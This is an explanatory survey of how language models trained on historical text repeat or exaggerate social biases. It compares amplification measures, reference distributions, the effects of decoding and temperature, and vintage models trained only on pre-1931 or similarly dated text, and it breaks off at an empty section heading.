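# Bias Amplification and Bias Reinforcement in Language Models Trained on Historical Text

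## What a model's bias is measured against

A language model generates text by predicting which words are likely to come next, which it learns to do from a very large collection of past writing, such as web pages, books and news. That writing carries the social patterns of the people who wrote it, such as which jobs go with "he", which groups appear as experts, and which groups hardly appear at all. The model learns these patterns along with grammar and facts. Its output may then repeat a pattern at about the strength it had in the text, exaggerate it, or show less of it because the developer intervened to reduce it. Which of these has happened depends on what the output is compared with.

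### Why training rewards repetition

Developers start with a base model, which only predicts text. The training procedure gives the model the start of a passage, and the model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). The procedure then adjusts the model's internal numbers so that the token that actually came next would have received a slightly higher probability. It repeats this process, often over trillions of words.

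Language models are trained to reduce a penalty called cross-entropy loss. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) write this loss as the average of −log p̂(x) over texts x drawn from the training distribution p, where p̂(x) is the probability the model gives to x. The loss is lowest when p̂ equals p, meaning that the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the training text.

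Suppose that after the words "the engineer said that", the training text continues with "she" 30% of the time and "he" 70%. A base model that gives "she" the probability q has an average loss of −0.3 ln q − 0.7 ln(1 − q). This is lowest at q = 0.3, where it is 0.611, compared with 0.693 at q = 0.5. So a model that treats the two pronouns alike has a higher loss than one that reproduces the imbalance, and further training pushes it back towards 30%. The loss does not depend on whether 30% is fair, up to date or true of engineers.

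The same formula also penalizes exaggeration. A model that gave "she" only 1% would have a loss of 1.39, more than twice the minimum. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (2025) describes the loss as a measure of coverage, since a model scores well only if it assigns probability to everything in the reference text, including rarer continuations. If a model's output is more skewed than its training text, the cause must be something other than this objective working as intended.

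A model's output can differ from its training text for several reasons. Kalai and colleagues note that a perfect match would require a prohibitive amount of data. In training, the model predicts the next word of real text, but in use it continues its own text, so its errors accumulate. Decoding, the rule that picks each word from the model's probabilities, can also change the output. If the rule always picks the likeliest word, the engineer above is "he" every time, and a 30% minority disappears from the output even though what the model learned has not changed. Developers also cannot simply train a model to produce a chosen rate. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Don't Just "Fix it in Post"*, give the example of someone who wants an image generator to show women in a profession at the rate in official labour statistics. Setting the share of women in the training data to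 that rate does not achieve this, and they know of no training method that does.

Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant, using example answers, people's preferences between answers, and rewards. It optimizes for a high score, so the output no longer has to match the frequencies in the earlier training text. *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models* (2026) reports that training on rewards concentrates probability on high-reward answers and makes outputs more alike. Biderman and colleagues think each stage could amplify, preserve or dampen a bias.

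### Why the text is not the world

A base model that matched its text exactly would still misdescribe the population, because people do not write about one another in proportion.

Part of this depends on who writes the text. The Global Media Monitoring Project, a network of researchers and women's organisations, codes one ordinary day of the world's news every five years. *GMMP 2025 Key Findings* (2025) reports that women were 26% of the people seen, heard or spoken about in print and broadcast news. Women were 41% of the reporters, and 29% of the people in their stories were women, compared with 24% in stories by men. The differences between regions were larger, with women making up about four in ten of the people in North American news and 19% in Asia and the Middle East. News is only one part of training text, so none of these figures is the share of women in any model's data, but they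 show how far a large body of factual writing can differ from a population that is half female. Language also narrows the pool of writers. Biderman and colleagues find that training data, where developers have released or described it, is often at least 90% English.

Text also gives a distorted picture of the world because people mention some things more than others, which linguists call reporting bias. Plane crashes get far more space in the news than motorcycle crashes, which may well be more common, and few people write down that grass is green; both examples appear in *Visual Commonsense in Pretrained Unimodal and Multimodal Models* (2022). *Event knowledge in large language models* (2022) concludes that how often texts describe an event is a poor guide to how often it occurs. *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?* (Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues, 2022) tested models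 on the typical colours of objects and concluded that very large ones can overcome some kinds of reporting bias that earlier work had found smaller ones to amplify. That result may not carry over from the colour of objects to the sex of managers.

*Gender Bias in Coreference Resolution* (Rudinger, Naradowsky and colleagues, 2018) provides a direct, though old, comparison between the gender of occupations in a large body of web news and figures from the U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS), which publishes the share of women and of racial and ethnic groups in each occupation. The correlation across occupations was 0.67, so the text did carry information about who does what. But it systematically underrepresented women, who were 38.5% of managers in the labour statistics and 5.18% of the managers mentioned in the text.

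Training text also becomes outdated. Developers rarely give a model a major update after release, as *LLMLagBench* (2025) observes, so its knowledge stops at a cutoff date. GPT-3 learned from web pages collected between 2016 and 2019, according to *No News is Good News* (2021). The share of women in an occupation can change a good deal after the cutoff. Women were 27.6% of chief executives in the United States in 2019, according to Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) data cited in *Bias Preservation in Machine Learning* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2021), and the more recent BLS figure is 33.0%. Text may also lag behind events at the time it is written. The nine-point rise in women's share of the news took thirty years, and only two of those points came after 2010.

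### Four reference distributions

A reference distribution is the set of shares with which one compares a model's output. Four of them matter for bias learned from old text:

- the training text, as in the share of women among the engineers it mentions;
- the present population, which may mean the people in an occupation or all the residents of a country;
- the population of an earlier period, for a story set in 1950 or a model trained only on text from before that date;
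- an equal split, which describes no population and expresses a norm.

An experiment by Zheng, He and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should Be Generated?*, shows how much the choice of baseline matters. They asked six current models, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Sonnet 5, to each create 30 characters who were chief executives in the United States. Depending on the model, between 77% and 100% of the characters were women. Women make up 33.0% of actual chief executives and 49.8% of residents, and an equal split would be 50%. An invented character has no true gender, so no single answer was a mistake, and bias can be measured only by comparing the gender shares across many answers with a chosen baseline.

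The literature uses loose terms for such results. Here, *bias amplification* means that the output is more skewed than a stated reference distribution, in the same direction. *A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification* (Hall, van der Maaten and colleagues, 2022) uses the training data as the reference, as did the first amplification score, from a 2017 study of photograph labelling. The survey *Fairness and Bias Mitigation in Computer Vision* (2024) explains that with this reference, nobody has to decide beforehand what fair shares would be. But a model with no amplification still has every bias of its data.

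*Statistical faithfulness* is how closely the output's shares match a stated reference. In *Bias and Fairness in Large Language Models*, Gallegos, Rossi and colleagues (2024) formally define a related property, "replicated distributions", which holds when a neutral word is as likely to occur with a given social group in the output as in a reference dataset. *Parity* is an equal share for each group. It is close to their "equal neutral associations", where "she" and "he" are equally likely in a neutral context. A *fairness correction* is a deliberate change that moves output away from the learned distribution towards a chosen norm. It becomes *overcorrection* when it overshoots its target or is applied to questions that called for an accurate answer.

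*Reinforcement* has no settled technical meaning. Gallegos and colleagues write that models often reflect existing biases and can also amplify them, and that either can reinforce inequity. Rudinger and colleagues use the phrase "reinforce and magnify" without separating the two. Here, bias reinforcement means that the output repeats a bias at about the strength of its source and so helps keep it in place. Counting pronouns cannot by itself show this last effect, which depends on how the output affects readers and later text.

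### An invented example

In this invented example, women hold 40% of the jobs in an occupation today. In the training text, they account for 30% of the occupation's gendered mentions, which are those where a pronoun, name or title shows the person's gender. Five models each write a thousand stories about someone in the occupation, from a prompt that doesn't specify the person's gender.

| Stories with a woman in the role | Against the training text (30%) | Against today's workforce (40%) | Against an equal split (50%) |
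|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | Amplification | Amplification | 35 points short |
| 30% | Faithful, repeats the bias | Amplification | 20 points short |
| 40% | Less skewed | Faithful | 10 points short |
| 50% | Skew gone | Skew gone | Parity |
| 65% | Skew reversed | Skew reversed | 15 points over |

The developer of the 30% model can truthfully report that it adds nothing to the bias of the training text, while a critic looking at the same thousand stories can truthfully report that they leave out one in four of the women who would appear at the workforce rate. Calling the model "accurate" is therefore unclear unless the report states whether it is being compared with the training text or the workforce.

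The 15% model looks bad in every column and is bad for most purposes, but if women held 15% of the occupation in 1985, it gives the right share for stories set in that year. The 40% model is faithful to the workforce. Someone may have corrected it, or copying errors may have happened to produce that share. We can't tell which from the share alone, because correction, unlike faithfulness or parity, is a fact about how a model was made. The 50% model reaches parity by exceeding the workforce share by ten points, which is overcorrection if the developer was aiming for the workforce share and a success if the aim was an equal split. The 65% model fits none of these aims, and the share for chief executives in Zheng and colleagues' experiment is even further from them.

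Measuring amplification requires knowing the direction of a model's deviation from its target as well as the size. *Who Defines Fairness?* (2026), a paper on image generators, scores output by squaring the difference between the observed and target share for each group and adding up the squares. Against the workforce figure, the 30% model and the 50% model both score 0.02, although the first has too few women and the second too many. The score therefore shows how far a model is from its target, but not whether it has amplified anything.

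The top row has a real counterpart in Rudinger and colleagues' study. They tested three programs for coreference resolution, the task of working out which person a pronoun refers to. Women were 38.5% of managers at work and 5.18% in the text, but none of the programs treated any manager as female. The explanation is the same as for decoding. A program that must pick a single answer can turn a difference in percentages into an absolute rule. These older systems interpreted sentences rather than writing them, so this result is weak evidence of the size of the effect in a current model.

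### Measures that a perfect copy always passes

Zheng and colleagues argue that a statistic can be correct without being the right standard for a model. The share of women among chief executives, for example, results from education, promotion and hiring, including discrimination, and an evaluator who adopts it as the target makes reproducing that outcome the goal. This would be justified for simulating a workforce or reconstructing a historical setting. For ordinary fiction, they prefer to use the residents of the place where the story is set, counting each person equally. They also object to giving each category an equal share, because splitting one category into two would give its members more weight even though the population hasn't changed.

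This last dispute hardly matters for gender, since 49.8% and 50% are practically the same, but it matters for small groups. They replaced resident shares with equal shares for race or ethnicity, religion and sexual orientation, leaving the models' outputs unchanged. The divergence scores for individual combinations of place, role and attribute, which range from 0 to 1, moved in either direction by an average of 0.28 to 0.36, depending on the model. They concede that their own preference rests on a premise about whose representation counts, and someone who rejects that premise has no reason to accept the target.

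In a legal argument about discrimination, Wachter and colleagues offer a test that sorts fairness measures by their assumptions. The test uses a hypothetical perfect predictor, which reproduces its target data with no errors. A measure is *bias-preserving* if the perfect predictor always satisfies it, and *bias-transforming* if the perfect predictor may fail it.

Equalized odds, a common measure of bias, requires a system's error rates to be the same for men and women. If a system learns from a firm's past hiring decisions and predicts them perfectly, it makes no errors for either group, so it passes however prejudiced the old managers were. Demographic parity instead requires the system to select men and women at the same rate, so the perfect predictor passes only if the old managers hired both at the same rate. Wachter and colleagues class thirteen of twenty measures in a 2018 review as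 bias-preserving.

"Bias Preservation in Machine Learning" calls a fairness measure bias-transforming if a model that perfectly reproduced its training data could still fail it. The paper applies this test to systems that make decisions about people, but it extends fairly easily to generated stories. Suppose women make up 30% of the characters in a given occupation in the training text. A model that reproduces this share exactly passes any measure that uses the text as its reference, including an amplification score. It fails parity, and it also fails a comparison with today's workforce if women's share of the occupation is now higher. Matching labour statistics is therefore a bias-transforming requirement for a model whose training text lags behind them, even though it sounds like plain accuracy.

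Neither kind of measure is safe to apply blindly. Bias-preserving measures need a record of the right answers, which may be biased or missing. A bank, for example, seldom learns whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid. Bias-transforming measures need someone to decide which differences between groups to remove. Wachter and colleagues, who favour these measures, give the example of a lender that enforces demographic parity without considering income. If past discrimination has left one group with lower salaries, some of its members will get loans they cannot repay, and the resulting bankruptcies could leave the group worse off.

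## The 2017 photograph-labelling study that defined amplification

The first amplification score came from research on photographs. In *Men Also Like Shopping*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2017) studied models that label what is happening in a picture and who is doing it. Unlike an invented story, each photograph has correct labels, and this difference matters when researchers apply the same score to language models.

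### The bias score

Zhao and colleagues used two collections of web photographs, imSitu and COCO. imSitu's labels give an activity, such as cooking, and the people and things that fill its roles, including the "agent" who does it. COCO's labels list objects, and the researchers took people's gender from human-written captions. The researchers kept 212 activities and 66 objects related to people. They trained a model on each collection to predict gender together with the activity or objects, so it can use one as a clue to the other.

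The bias score of a label o towards a group g is the group's share of the label's gendered occurrences:

b(o, g) = c(o, g) / Σ c(o, g′)

Here c(o, g) is the number of times the label appears with the group, and the sum runs over all groups g′. With two genders, a score above 0.5 means that the label leans towards that gender. Let b₀ be the score in the training labels and b₁ the score in the model's predictions for new photographs from the same collection. The mean amplification is then

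(1/|O|) Σ [b₁(o, g) − b₀(o, g)]

where |O| is the number of labels and the sum covers only the pairs in which the group already has more than an equal share in training. In other words, for each activity one takes the gender that leads in the training data, works out how much its share rises in the predictions, and averages these changes over all activities.

Men are 33% of the agents in imSitu's training photographs of cooking, but only 16% in the trained model's predictions. The women's share therefore rises from 67% to 84%, an amplification of 0.17 for this activity. (The paper's abstract describes the same result as a disparity that grows from 33% to 68%. Those figures are gaps between the women's share and the men's.)

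The mean amplification across all imSitu activities was 0.050, or five percentage points. It was 0.072 for activities in which one gender made up more than 70% of the people in the training data. Men were 40% of the people serving in the training data but 12% in the model's predictions, and their share of the people tuning something rose from 88% to 100%. Only 46% of activities showed any amplification, so the average combines some large increases with many cases of no change or a decrease.

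### Holding predictions near the training ratio

Zhao and colleagues left the trained model alone and changed how it chooses among possible labels. Their method works as follows:

1. For each activity, take the men's share in the training data and allow a margin of 0.05 on either side. For cooking, the permitted range is 28% to 38%.
2. Give every test photograph its highest-scoring labels, as usual.
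3. Count the men and women for each activity across the whole test set, and find the shares that fall outside their range.
4. For each broken limit, raise a penalty, which starts at zero, on the combination that occurs too often, such as "woman" with "cooking".
5. Label all the photographs again with the penalties included, and repeat until every share is in range or 100 rounds have passed.

The penalty is the same for every photograph, so the first labels to change are those where "woman" scored only slightly higher than "man". The method needs the whole test set at once because a gender ratio can only be calculated across a set of photographs.

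The correction partly worked, raising men's share of the predicted cooks from 16% to 20%, still well below the 33% in the training photographs. On the test photographs, mean amplification fell from 0.042 to 0.025 for imSitu and from 0.040 to 0.021 for COCO, while accuracy fell by at most 0.13 percentage points.

Even complete success would have left the original bias in place, because the goal was to match the ratio in the training data, where only a third of the cooks are men.

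### The oven and the two directions

*Directional Bias Amplification* (Wang and Russakovsky, 2021) re-examined the COCO predictions and found that the 2017 formula could get the direction of a change in bias wrong. Men are 56% of the people in photographs with an oven, and because that is more than half, the formula classes ovens as male-leaning. But COCO has about 2.5 times as many men as women, so if gender and ovens were unrelated, a man and an oven would appear together in 1.29% of photographs. They appear together in only 1.03%. The model exaggerated the link between women and ovens, lowering the men's share by ten points, and the formula counted this as a reduction in bias.

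Their second objection is that the measure does not distinguish between two causes of amplification. In a model that predicts both gender and objects, a person's gender can distort the predicted object, or the object can distort the predicted gender. Men were 70% of the people pictured with keyboards but 83% of those the model predicted. When Wang and Russakovsky separated the two directions, they found that the model detected keyboards too rarely in photographs of men (in 0.20% of them, when the true figure was 0.32%). It also labelled 78% of the people in photographs with keyboards as men, when the true figure was 70%. The amplification therefore came from how the model predicted gender, and a better keyboard detector would not have fixed it.

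Their replacement gives a separate score for each direction:

BiasAmp = (1 / |A||T|) Σ [yₐₜ Δₐₜ + (1 − yₐₜ)(−Δₐₜ)]

The sum runs over all groups a in A and all labels t in T. The switch yₐₜ is 1 if the group and the label occur together more often than they would by chance, that is, if P(a, t) > P(a)P(t), and 0 otherwise. This comparison corrects the oven error. The change Δₐₜ depends on the direction:

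- from group to label, it is the rate at which the model predicts t for members of a, minus the true rate;
- from label to group, it is the share of photographs with t in which the model predicts a, minus the true share.

When the switch is 0 the sign flips, so making a rare combination even rarer also counts as amplification.

Wang and Russakovsky also found a much simpler remedy for the original COCO result. The model predicted a man in 75.6% of photographs, but men appeared in 71.2%. They adjusted the threshold, the level of confidence required to predict "man", until the two rates matched. This cut the 2017 score from 0.040 to 0.001, whereas the constraints cut it to 0.021. The adjustment probably worked because 87% of COCO's objects appear more often with men than with women, so predicting "man" too often raises the score for nearly all of them.

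The 0.001 average doesn't mean that every object stayed close to its training ratio, because increases and decreases cancel out. In *Men Also Do Laundry*, Zhao, Andrews and Xiang (2023; the first author is a different Zhao) trained a model on altered pictures of handwritten digits. Its score on the 2017 measure was about zero, even though the two changes being averaged were +0.61 and −0.60.

### Accuracy and the likeliest answer

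Wang and Russakovsky point out that a perfectly accurate model has zero amplification, which makes the score bias-preserving in the sense introduced earlier. So the goal of removing amplification, unlike the goal of parity, is always compatible with perfect accuracy.

An imperfect model's most accurate labels, though, can amplify the imbalance in the data. In an invented set of 100 photographs of cooks, 33 show men. The person is easy to see in 60 photographs, and the model correctly labels 20 men and 40 women. In the other 40, which show 13 men and 27 women, the cook has turned away. The model can judge these only by the cooking, and it correctly gives "woman" a probability of 27 in 40 for each. But if it must name one gender, its most accurate answer is "woman" in all 40 cases. Its labels for the whole set are then 20% men, although 33% of the cooks are men.

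This model gets 87 photographs right. It could restore the true ratio by answering "man" in 13 randomly chosen unclear cases, but then it would get only about 82 right on average. Leino, Black and colleagues (2018), in *Feature-Wise Bias Amplification*, proved this more generally for a simplified kind of data. When the evidence about each case is weak compared with the overall frequencies, even the most accurate possible classifier predicts the more common class too often, and any correction makes it less accurate. They also identified an avoidable kind of amplification, in which a model trained on too little data relies too heavily on many weak clues. Removing some of those clues reduced the bias without lowering accuracy.

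In *Mitigating Gender Bias Amplification in Distribution by Posterior Regularization*, Jia, Meng and colleagues (2020) compared amplification in a model's top answers on imSitu with amplification in the probabilities behind them. Mean amplification was 0.097 in the top answers and 0.032 in the probabilities. By this measure, about two thirds of the effect comes from choosing a single answer, and the rest is already in the probabilities. They suspected overfitting, because the probabilities became more extreme when training went on too long. Their 0.097 is about twice the 2017 figure for the same collection, so the comparison within their study is more informative than either number alone.

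### Temperature

A language model usually draws its next word, or token, at random according to its probabilities, after a setting called temperature has sharpened or flattened them. *Reliability Under Randomness* (2026) gives the standard description, in which a temperature of 1 leaves the learned probabilities unchanged, a temperature near 0 gives almost all the probability to the most likely token, and a temperature above 1 makes less likely tokens more probable. Che, Haque and colleagues (2026) give the exact rule in *Who Gets Unmasked?*, which is that a temperature of T raises the odds between two options to the power 1/T.

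Suppose that a model gives "he" 70% and "she" 30%, and that this one word settles the gender of the character. At a temperature of 0.5 the power is 2, so the odds of 7 to 3 become 49 to 9:

0.7² / (0.7² + 0.3²) = 0.49 / 0.58 ≈ 0.84

The split is now about 84/16. At a temperature of 0.2 it would be about 99/1, and at 2 it would narrow to about 60/40. Temperature doesn't change the model's learned probabilities, so two people who test the same model at different temperatures can reach different conclusions about whether it amplifies bias. Some systems also discard the least likely words before drawing, which can remove a small group from the output.

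The assumption that one word decides a character's gender is a strong one, because a story reveals gender through names, pronouns and earlier details, which the model generates one after another. Che and colleagues tested an ordinary language model, Qwen2.5-7B, and found that always choosing the most likely word raised the overall share of women in its stories only from 78.6% to 81.7%. But that figure combines many occupations, so some could have moved towards all women while others moved towards all men. Measurements of the language model OLMo, described later, test the effect of decoding settings more directly.

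They mainly studied a newer design, the diffusion language model, which starts with blanks and fills them in over several steps. One such model, LLaDA, gave a 66% probability that a story's manager was a woman, but with its default settings it wrote a female manager in only 21% of stories. The default procedure proposes a word for each blank and keeps the proposals with the highest probability, so it tends to discard less likely words. It also tends to fill in male-leaning context before it reaches the first pronoun. This reversed the model's original leaning for managers, though across 60 occupations it usually exaggerated the leaning. Raising the temperature did little to reduce these effects.

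### When training amplifies

The rule for choosing an answer cannot explain the amplification that Jia and colleagues found in the probabilities. Hall and colleagues ran an experiment in which they controlled the bias, to find out when amplification occurs. They sorted small pictures of clothes, animals and other objects into two arbitrary classes, and created two artificial groups by inverting the colours of some pictures. In one version, they inverted 20% of the pictures in the first class and 80% in the second, so inversion was a useful but unreliable clue to the class. They then used the directional score to measure how much the trained models over-relied on inversion.

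When the data had no bias, there was none to amplify. Amplification generally grew with the bias in the data, until that bias was so close to its maximum that it had little room to increase. This fits the 2017 finding that bias increased most for the most skewed activities.

Early in training, the models relied on whether a picture was inverted, which is easy to spot, and amplified the bias strongly. As they learned to recognize the objects, they relied on inversion less and amplified the bias less. Hall and colleagues then swapped the roles, so that the model had to predict inversion and the type of object marked the group. Early in training, these models reduced the bias instead. The researchers concluded that amplification occurs mainly when a picture's group is easier to recognize than the class the model has to predict.

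Model size had a less regular effect. Models with too little capacity amplified bias most, presumably because they could learn only the easy clue, but very large models amplified it more than mid-sized ones. Beyond a certain point, more training data reduced amplification. Models trained on very little data also amplified less, perhaps because they had not learned the bias. Amplification was only weakly linked to overconfidence.

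Hall and colleagues therefore recommend that developers consider amplification when they tune a model's size, training time and regularization (a penalty that discourages extreme internal values). The setting that best limited amplification was not quite the best for accuracy. In *An Effective Theory of Bias Amplification*, Subramonian, Bell and colleagues (2024) give similar advice based on a mathematical analysis of simple models, in which choosing the right penalty or stopping training earlier can avoid amplification. However, they define amplification differently, as an increase in the gap in error between two groups when one model is used for both instead of a separate model for each.

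These findings don't establish how a large language model behaves. Hall and colleagues tested only two-way decisions about images, and they list language modelling among the settings that still need study. The same mechanism could operate in text, since a name or pronoun is an easy clue to gender.

### Balanced data

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2018) found in *Balanced Datasets Are Not Enough* that giving the model equal numbers of men and women for every label barely changed the amplification. They measured it by "leakage", which is how accurately a second program can guess a person's gender from the object labels alone. Amplification is the leakage from the model's predictions minus the leakage from the true labels, after random errors are added to the true labels to match the model's accuracy. For COCO, it was 9.93 percentage points with the original data and 10.37 after balancing.

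They attribute this to features that nobody has labelled and that therefore can't be balanced. If children often appear in photographs of cooking, and more often with women than with men, a model may use the children as a sign of cooking and so connect cooking with women, even when the cooking photographs contain equal numbers of men and women.

The directional score cannot detect this. Tokas, Nair and Kerner (2024), in *DPA*, object that the score is zero on balanced data whatever the model does. For predictions of gender, this follows from the formula. No combination occurs more often than chance in balanced data, so the switch is 0 for both men and women. The two predicted shares must add up to 100%, so any increase for men is an equal decrease for women, and the two terms cancel.

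Tokas and colleagues tested this on balanced COCO photographs by covering more and more of each person, which forced the model to guess gender from the background. The directional score stayed at 0.0000. Their own score, which also uses a second program's guesses but keeps the two directions separate, rose from 0.023 to 0.104. This score is the difference between the model's bias and the data's bias, divided by their sum, so it lies between −1 and 1.

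They don't recommend the newer score for every purpose. Suppose 200 men and 100 women apply for jobs, and a firm hires 50 of the men and 25 of the women. The hiring rate is 25% for both, so the directional score starts from zero bias, which seems right. The newer score starts from a positive bias because the four groups of hired and rejected men and women differ in size, so it may understate the bias a model adds. It also gives only an overall figure, so amplification for one activity can hide a reduction for another.

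### Moving the score to generated content

A further difficulty in comparing generated content with training data is that the two may not describe the same thing. In *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023) compared pictures of occupations from the image generator Stable Diffusion with its training pictures, and at first found considerable amplification. But the training captions often stated the person's gender, while the researchers' prompts did not. Once they accounted for such differences, the amplification fell drastically. A fair test of a language model should likewise use reference passages that resemble the prompt, including in whether they mention gender.

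Text can also carry bias that a count of labels misses. In *A Woman with a Knife or A Knife with a Woman?*, Nair, Tokas and Kerner (2025) selected picture captions in which men and women appeared equally often with each object, but with different verbs. In one set, 90% of the captions about men used one verb and 90% of those about women used another. Scores based on counts of genders and objects showed no bias in these captions, but a program given the captions with the gender words removed guessed the gender correctly 89% of the time.

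The largest difficulty is that most generated text has no true answer, so the amplification score depends on what the text is compared with. Wang and Russakovsky showed this with FitBERT, a language model that fills in blanks in sentences. They gave it sentences about occupations and measured how strongly the occupation influenced its choice of pronoun. The same answers scored +0.137 against an equal split between "he" and "she", and +0.037 against the pronouns that accompany those occupations in English Wikipedia, part of the model's training text. They scored −0.125 against U.S. labour figures for 2016, which would count as a reduction in bias. The answers also favoured "he" overall, which increased the skew in some occupations and reduced it in others, so much of this preference cancelled out of the average.

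## Models trained on dated text, from word vectors to talkie

The models described so far learned from text of many dates mixed together. Researchers who train a model on text from a single period can compare what it learned with a census from the same years. It is harder to tell whether the model accurately represents the people who lived then or only those who got into print.

### Word vectors and the census

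The first models that researchers used in this way were sets of word vectors, also called word embeddings, which represent each word as a list of numbers and cannot generate text. Words that appear in similar contexts get similar vectors in training, so if "nurse" often appears near "she" and "her", its vector ends up close to theirs. In 2017, Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan showed that word vectors contain biases known from psychological tests. *Gender stereotypes embedded in natural language* describes their measure as how much closer male words are than female words to, for example, career words as opposed to family words.

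Garg, Schiebinger and colleagues (2018), in *Word Embeddings Quantify 100 Years of Gender and Ethnic Stereotypes*, applied the idea to history. They used separate sets of vectors trained on American text from successive decades, and gave each occupation o a score:

score(o) = ‖v(o) − v(men)‖ − ‖v(o) − v(women)‖

Here v(o) is the occupation's vector, v(men) is the average vector of words such as "he" and "man", and v(women) is the average for words such as "she" and "woman". The double bars stand for distance, so a positive score means the occupation is closer to the women's average.

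They then compared the scores with women's share of the same occupations in the US Census. Garg and colleagues found that changes in the vectors closely tracked changes in the workforce over the decades. The scores matched women's share less closely when individual occupations were compared. In vectors trained on Google News, women's share of an occupation accounted for about half of the variation in its score (r² = 0.499, a correlation of about 0.7). The review *Using word embeddings to investigate cultural biases* instead gives 0.50 as the correlation. Members of the team had earlier shown how to remove such stereotypes from word vectors. The team told Stanford News (2018) that researchers could also leave the stereotypes in and use the vectors as a "historical lens".

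A close match of this kind can't show whether the text exaggerates. The score is a difference between two distances, so no value of it corresponds to a percentage such as 30% women. Two sets of figures can also rise and fall together while one stays far below the other, as in Rudinger and colleagues' comparison of web text with labour statistics.

### Bestsellers from seven decades

Researchers can count the answers given by a model that writes text. In *Fine-Tuned LLMs are "Time Capsules" for Tracking Societal Bias Through Books*, Madhusudan, Morabito and colleagues (2025) collected 593 novels, mostly from American bestseller lists, and sorted them by decade from the 1950s to the 2010s. They fine-tuned (further trained) Llama 3 70B, Gemini 1.0 Pro and Mixtral 8x7B on one decade's novels at a time, producing seven versions of each model. Each version then completed sentences such as "The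 CEO of the company I am interviewing for is" fifty times, and GPT-4 sorted the answers by gender.

For Llama, the results were as follows. The last two columns are calculated from the first two.

| Decade of the novels | Woman | Man | Neither or unclear | Women as a share of answers with a man or woman |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1950s | 8% | 60% | 32% | 12% |
| 1960s | 4% | 50% | 46% | 7% |
| 1970s | 8% | 62% | 30% | 11% |
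| 1980s | 4% | 62% | 34% | 6% |
| 1990s | 12% | 36% | 52% | 25% |
| 2000s | 12% | 36% | 52% | 25% |
| 2010s | 22% | 42% | 36% | 34% |

The overall trend is clear enough, but the individual steps are small. Madhusudan and colleagues link the rise in women from 4% to 12% in the 1990s to third-wave feminism, but each version gave only fifty answers, so this is a rise from two women to six. The number of men fell at the same point, mostly because more answers left the gender open.

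To attribute these answers to the novels, the researchers had to rule out the models' earlier training as the cause. They compared each tuned model with its original version and found that the answers had changed. They also measured how many of the people, places and organisations in the 1950s novels appeared in the model's output, and for Llama this overlap rose from 0.4% to 23.4%. Then they compared the three models with one another. Averaged over the decades, the nurse was a woman in 73%, 69% and 72% of answers, and the chief executive was a man in 47%, 50% and 53%. Because the three models differ in design and earlier training, Madhusudan and colleagues attribute the agreement to the books.

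That last comparison is weaker than it looks, because all three models had probably already learned from much the same web text, which commonly links nurses with women. The models also match less closely than the figures for men suggest, since women were 26% of the chief executives for Gemini and 10% for Llama. The trend within Llama is better evidence because its seven versions had the same starting point, so the differences between them should come from the novels, apart from chance.

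Even so, the novels cannot account for everything in the answers. When the researchers applied the older method to the 1950s novels, it produced no score for "CEO" because the term did not occur in them. They count it as an advantage that their tuned model could answer anyway, but a model cannot learn who chief executives are from books that never mention them. The tuned model must have combined its earlier training with the novels' general picture of men and women. Also, when asked to complete a sentence about a mathematician, the 1950s version of Llama produced a Black mathematician in 28% of answers and a white one in 20%. That pattern is unlikely to have come from the bestsellers of the 1950s.

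Their objections to word vectors are reasonable, though. The vectors depend on how many neighbouring words training considers, and changing that number from five to ten changed whether "nurse" lay closer to men's words or to non-binary ones. Words can also occur together for irrelevant reasons, as "woman" and "doctor" do when a text describes a woman visiting her doctor.

Neither study measures amplification, which would require counting the men and women who run companies in the novels themselves and comparing the result with the 60% and the 8%.

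### Asking a modern model to write as if it were 1913

A cheaper method is to ask a modern model to imitate the past without retraining it. In *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?*, Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens (2025) gave GPT-4o passages from books published between 1905 and 1914, told it the date, and asked it to continue in the same style. A program they had trained to estimate publication dates placed most of the continuations in the twenty-first century. Giving GPT-4o twenty examples of period prose worked no better than giving it one. GPT-1914, a small model they trained only on books from 1880 to 1914, wrote less coherently, but the program's date estimates for its text nearly matched those for real books.

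The fine-tuned model's output also passed the dating program's test, but expert readers could often tell it from real period writing. They saw four unlabelled answers to the same question and had to pick the one from a period book. They picked the real passage 56% of the time, the fine-tuned model's answer 30% of the time, and GPT-4o's ordinary answer 10% of the time.

Even experts found it difficult to judge individual answers. When three of them rated answers one at a time as plausible or anachronistic for 1914, they disagreed on one in five and often had to look things up. Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens mention the difficulty of deciding how ethnocentric an answer must be to be plausible for that year. A modern model that has learned to avoid ethnocentric remarks is likely to be less ethnocentric than writers of the period were, and readers today can't reliably judge how ethnocentric those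 writers were.

### Training only on old text

Researchers who want to avoid the problem altogether can build a vintage language model, which is trained only on text written before a chosen date. In *History LLMs*, Göttlich, Loibner and Voth argue that this is worth the expense because no prompt can remove what a model has learned from later text, just as a historian of the 1938 Munich Agreement can't forget the war that followed.

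Their own models, called Ranke-4B after the historian Leopold von Ranke, have 4 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) and come in several versions, with cutoff dates between 1913 and 1946. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) present talkie, which has 13 billion parameters and was the largest vintage model at its release. They trained it on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931, including books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and court decisions. They chose the end of 1930 because works up to that date are out of copyright in the United States. In *Wieszcz-XIX*, Kocur (2026) trained Polish models on a much smaller scale, with 3.1 billion words published between 1800 and 1918. The largest of the three models has 349 million parameters, and training all three cost about $104.

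The models are trained in the usual way, to predict the next token. Most of the difficulty is in preparing the text, since software has to recognise every word from a scanned page. In an experiment by Levine and colleagues, a model trained on pages transcribed by conventional software learned 30% as efficiently as one trained on human transcriptions of the same pages, and simple cleaning raised this to 70%. Kocur drew twenty short passages from the scanned Polish text and tried to correct them by hand. Nine could not be repaired, for example because the software had interleaved the lines of two newspaper columns.

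### How later text gets in

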